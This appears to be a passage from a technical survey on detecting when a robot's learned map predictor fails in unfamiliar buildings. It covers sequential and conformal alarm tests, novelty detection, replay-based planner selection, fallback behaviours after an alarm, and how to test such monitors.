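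Timans and colleagues run many such bets in parallel, one for each setting of the model. A map monitor could, for example, track three thresholds for calling a cell free (a predicted chance of being occupied below 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05) and drop each one when its bet reaches 20. The robot would become more cautious as thresholds were dropped, and would ignore predictions only when none was left. However, the 5% guarantee applies to each threshold separately and does not cover a robot that keeps switching to whichever one looks best.

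Combining everything the robot sees on one frontier visit into a single loss is better than scoring each cell separately, because a single missed wall spans many cells and would make the wealth grow far too quickly. Cells are the wrong unit for conformal calibration too. Visits within a building still resemble each other, so an ordinary office that is harder than average may trigger a false alarm.

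The ranking argument behind conformal prediction avoids both problems. The researcher runs the robot in 19 held-out buildings and records the highest running score in each. The robot raises an alarm if its score in a new building exceeds all 19 values. If the new building is of the same kind, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the software checks and however strongly the cells depend on each other.

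A running average also reacts slowly to a late change. If the average loss is 0.05 over 400 visits and the robot then enters a wing where it is 0.25, the running average takes about 133 more visits to pass 0.10. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every visit and raises an alarm when any of the tests is triggered. The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ visits, so δ = 0.05 guarantees an average of only 20 visits before a false alarm, and a practical monitor needs a much smaller δ.

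Early in a run, the robot has few measurements against which to score its predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements scarce true labels with labels from a second model. Suppose the second model's labels give an average loss of 0.04 on many unobserved cells. On the few observed cells, the average loss is 0.09 with the true labels and 0.05 with the second model's labels. The corrected estimate is 0.04 + (0.09 − 0.05) = 0.08. Such estimates are right on average, however poor the second model is, but only if the labelled examples are a random sample of all examples. In map prediction, the labelled cells are mostly near the robot, so the method needs separate corrections for near and distant cells.

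### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Scoring can raise an alarm only after the network has made at least a few mistakes. Novelty detection examines the network's input instead, so it can raise an alarm before the robot acts on a bad prediction.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images. This network compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It rebuilds images like those in its training set well and others badly, so a large error marks an image as novel. The robot then switches from its main network to a safe standard behaviour. In familiar kinds of environment, the main network let the robot drive 50% faster than the standard behaviour.

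The detector can also guide training. Richter's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes a robot that can start with no training. Everything is novel at first, so the robot drives cautiously, labels its own recordings and trains on them, which expands the range of environments it treats as familiar. But its collision predictions replace the planner's usual safety constraints, so a novel scene that the detector fails to recognise as novel could lead to a crash.

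Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, avoid a hard switch between two behaviours. They estimate the collision risk of 11 possible movements with five networks, each run 20 times with random parts switched off. The robot picks the movement with the lowest

200 × variance + 25 × mean collision probability + 2 × seconds to the goal.

Suppose one movement has a mean risk of 0.02, a variance of 0.05 and 3 s to go, giving a total penalty of 0.5 + 10 + 6 = 16.5. Another has a mean risk of 0.05, a variance of 0.005 and 4 s to go, giving 1.25 + 1 + 8 = 10.25. The robot takes the second, although its predicted risk is higher, because the networks agree more closely about it. In simulation, this method led to fewer collisions with unfamiliar moving obstacles than a version that ignored the variance. Because it relies on disagreement between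 networks, it cannot detect errors that they all share.

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) builds the detector into the navigation network itself. It retrains networks that steer by camera images so that, for familiar images, their internal values stay close to a standard normal distribution. The novelty score is the divergence from that distribution. For one internal value with a standard deviation of 1, the score is half the squared mean, so a mean of 3 scores 4.5. To set the threshold, the method finds the largest rise in the score above the average in each of a set of recorded successful drives, then takes a high quantile of those rises. This is the same idea as taking the highest running score in each building.

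When the score passes the threshold, a second technique marks the parts of the image that contributed most. If these parts are on the right, the robot turns left, and if they are on the left, it turns right. If they are in the middle or on both sides, it retraces its recent movements. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks for help. The tests included blacked-out cameras, blocked paths, people appearing suddenly at close range and goal images unrelated to the surroundings. A four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot completed a 300 m route, partly indoors, without human intervention.

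One version of the detector reacted to chairs and tables before they were a problem, but detectors that rebuild the image reacted too little at blocked paths. A blank wall has so little detail that a network can rebuild it easily even if the robot has never faced one.

*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) measured how well different signals predict collisions in simulated buildings, where agents follow written instructions. The agents' own outputs had a ROC-AUC between 0.30 and 0.67, and the same signal could indicate danger in one agent and safety in another. The shape of the space, taken from depth images, scored 0.76 to 0.83 on one set of tasks, and the record of recent movements scored 0.86 to 0.98. The movement record predicts collisions well partly because an agent that has just been blocked tends to hit the same obstacle again. Only the depth images help predict the first contact. A monitor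 should therefore use some evidence from outside the network it monitors.

### Familiar rooms in an unfamiliar arrangement

Novelty detection cannot find a shift that leaves the input looking normal. For example, a school may have corridors and classrooms with the same dimensions as the offices in the training plans, but arranged around a courtyard. Every partial map of a corridor with doors could have come from an office, so the novelty score stays low, and the predictor fills the courtyard with a second row of rooms. Only scoring the prediction against later observations can expose the error, once the robot reaches the courtyard. Novelty detection can also raise false alarms. If a familiar office gets new carpets, the camera images look novel, but the layout is as predictable as before.

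Paudel and Stein built simulated mazes that isolate this problem. In Maze-Green, a green path on a grey floor leads from the start to the goal. In Maze-Gray, the floor is green and the path to the goal is grey. In Maze-Random, the green path leads nowhere in particular. All three use the same colours but differ in which colour, if any, marks the route to the goal. Similarly, of two kinds of generated office, Office-Diff swaps the wall colours that hallways and rooms have in Office-Base.

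In *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction*, Paudel and Stein (2023) trained Learning over Subgoals planners, which estimate how likely each frontier is to lead to the goal, on 500 maps of each kind. They then ran these planners in other environments, along with a non-learned planner that assumes every frontier could lead to the goal. These are the average trip lengths, with a dash for combinations they did not report.

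| Planner trained in | Maze-Green | Maze-Gray | Maze-Random | Office-Base | Office-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 206 | 194 | 177 | 449 | 477 |
| Maze-Green | 150 | 483 | 558 | 1,668 | 1,760 |
| Maze-Gray | 619 | 154 | 419 | – | – |
| Maze-Random | 232 | 238 | 180 | – | – |
| Office-Base | 259 | – | – | 443 | 642 |
| Office-Diff | 306 | – | – | 943 | 425 |

A planner mismatched to its environment could make trips about four times as long as the matching planner would. Swapping the colours of the office walls alone lengthened trips by 50% to 110%. The planner without learning was never more than 37% worse than the best planner for the environment, and was the best in Maze-Random.

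### Replaying the other planners after each trip

A robot with several planners has to find out which one suits its environment. It could try each one repeatedly, but every trial of a bad planner means a long trip. Paudel and Stein reduce the number of trials by replaying each trip with the planners that did not control the robot.

During a trip, the robot records its positions, its panoramic camera images and the final partial map. Afterwards, the software simulates another planner on that map from the same starting point, with a simulated laser scanner that reveals only what the robot would have seen. When the planner needs an image of a frontier, the software supplies the one taken from the nearest recorded position with a view of it. Replaying the planner that drove the robot reproduces its route exactly.

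The difficulty comes when the replayed planner heads into space that the real robot never saw. Nobody knows what it would have found there, so the software computes a lower bound on the trip's cost. It can do so in three ways:

- The optimistic bound treats all unseen space as free. Each time the replayed robot tries to leave the known map, the software computes the shortest route to the goal through that frontier, then closes the frontier and continues. The bound is the shortest of these routes.
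- The simply-connected bound assumes that no undiscovered route to the goal exists. The software blocks each exit from the known map, the replayed robot turns back, and the bound is the total distance that it drives.
- The weighted bound is an average of the two, weighted by the estimated chance p that a shorter undiscovered route exists.

With an optimistic bound of 120, a simply-connected bound of 400 and p = 0.5, the weighted bound is 260. Only the optimistic bound is valid everywhere. The simply-connected bound is valid in a maze without loops but can be too high in an office with connected hallways.

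For the next trip, the robot picks the planner with the lowest value of

max( B, C − 100 √(ln k / n) ),

where C is the planner's average cost over the n trips that it drove, k is the number of trips so far, and B averages its real costs and its replay bounds. Without B, this is a standard method for what statisticians call a bandit problem, which gives rarely tried options the benefit of the doubt.

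Suppose planner 1 has driven nine trips at an average cost of 170, and planner 2 has driven one trip at a cost of 260. The standard method gives planner 1 a value of 170 − 51 = 119 and planner 2 a value of 260 − 152 = 108, so it picks planner 2, which has the lower value. But if replays of the other nine trips show that planner 2 would have cost at least 240 on average, its B is 242. Planner 1's B is about 169, so the robot stays with planner 1 and avoids another bad trip.

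Paudel and Stein simulated 200 deployments of 100 trips for each environment, using only maps that were not used to train the planners. The results below show how much the replay method reduced cumulative regret after 100 trips, compared with the standard method. Cumulative regret is a running total of how much worse the selection did than the best single planner.

| Environment | Optimistic bound | Weighted bound, p = 0.5 | Simply-connected bound |
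|---|---|---|---|
| Maze-Green | 75% | – | 88% |
| Maze-Gray | 72% | – | 85% |
| Maze-Random | 74% | – | 84% |
| Office-Base | 14% | 90% | 96% |
| Office-Diff | 12% | 67% | 66% |

Paudel and Stein report a reduction of 67% to 96%. Both ends of that range come from the offices, where the bounds they used are not strictly valid. With the strict bound, the reduction in the offices was only 12% to 14%. The mazes have no loops, so the bounds are valid there, and the reduction was 84% to 88%. The approximate bounds still worked well in practice. After ten trips in Office-Base, the average trip length was 648 with the standard method, 454 with the simply-connected bound, and 443 with the best planner.

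The method cannot help on the first trip, for which Paudel and Stein chose a planner at random. Starting with the planner without learning instead would limit the possible loss. The method also works only for planners whose decisions the software can reconstruct from slightly different viewpoints. It should work for planners that use occupancy-grid predictors, since replay can regenerate the partial map for any position in the known area.

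### What the robot does after an alarm

The simplest fallback is to ignore the predictions and plan on the observed map. In Paudel and Stein's simulations, this would have made trips 0% to 37% longer than with the best planner. Another option is a predictor that needs no training, such as MAPLE. In either case, the software must remove the old predictions from the planner's map, which it can do if it has stored them separately. On Achey and colleagues' walking robot, predictions inserted at start-up still affected the map after the robot had begun exploring.

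When a robot relies on predicted floor to drive faster, slowing down in an unfamiliar environment helps only if it starts early enough. The racing car in the corridor tests could not stop within its camera's range at 4 m/s, so an alarm at that speed would come too late for it to avoid an obstacle just beyond its view. Lütjens and colleagues also note that slowing or stopping is not always safe, for example on a motorway. A robot on an empty office floor can usually stop safely, but one crossing a forklift's path may not be safe if it stops.

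The third option is to ask a person. *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* proposes that a robot should either avoid novel places or stop and call for help, because even rare failures can be too expensive. But calls take up staff time. If a fleet makes 100 runs a day with a 5% false-alarm rate per run, it will make about five needless calls daily. InFeR reduces this load by having the robot try to recover before it calls.

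Switching repeatedly between planning with and without predictions can be worse than doing either alone. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a 40 m corridor. The planner with predictions would send it to the left end, and the planner without them would send it to the right. If the monitor switches planners every 5 m, the robot shuttles around the middle and reaches neither end. A designer can prevent this by allowing a switch only when the robot reaches a frontier. Lütjens and colleagues add that abrupt switches make a vehicle uncomfortable and hard for others to predict, so their method steers around uncertain areas in advance.

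Returning to the predictor should take more evidence than abandoning it. While the robot ignores the predictor, the software can keep running it in the background and scoring its predictions. Timans and colleagues describe the reverse bet, which gains wealth when predictions are good and is valid if the error rate stays constant. With ε = 0.1 and a stake of 1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and each error multiplies it by 0.1. Reaching 20 takes 32 successes in a row, whereas three consecutive errors raised the alarm in the earlier example. Each error along the way adds about 24 to the number of successes needed.

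### Testing the monitor

Developers need to test a monitor in environments other than those used to set its thresholds. The tests should include changes that harm navigation and changes that only affect appearance. Useful measures are the share of familiar buildings with a false alarm, the share of harmful changes the monitor misses, and how far the robot drives before an alarm.

These figures matter because they affect the robot's travel. Suppose the Maze-Gray planner from the table makes 10% of its trips in Maze-Green and the rest in Maze-Gray.

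| Strategy | Average trip length |
|---|---|
| Always use the learned planner | 201 |
| Never use it | 196 |
| Monitor with 10% false alarms that catches 80% of the unfamiliar mazes | 171 |
| Perfect monitor | 159 |

These figures assume the alarm comes at the start of the trip. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor that catches only about a fifth of the unfamiliar mazes is no better than never using the learned planner.

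The tests should also violate the monitor's assumptions. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) uses a sequential test to decide when a simulated robot has scanned a cell often enough to enter it. The robot completed all 324 missions on 18 unfamiliar maps without a collision and needed 45% fewer scans than with a fixed four scans per position. The proof assumes that sensor errors are independent from one scan to the next. When Korchi and Waga instead gave each cell a persistent error, the robot completed none of its 54 missions. Prediction errors within one building can persist in the same way, so tests of a map monitor should repeat the same mistake at every door.
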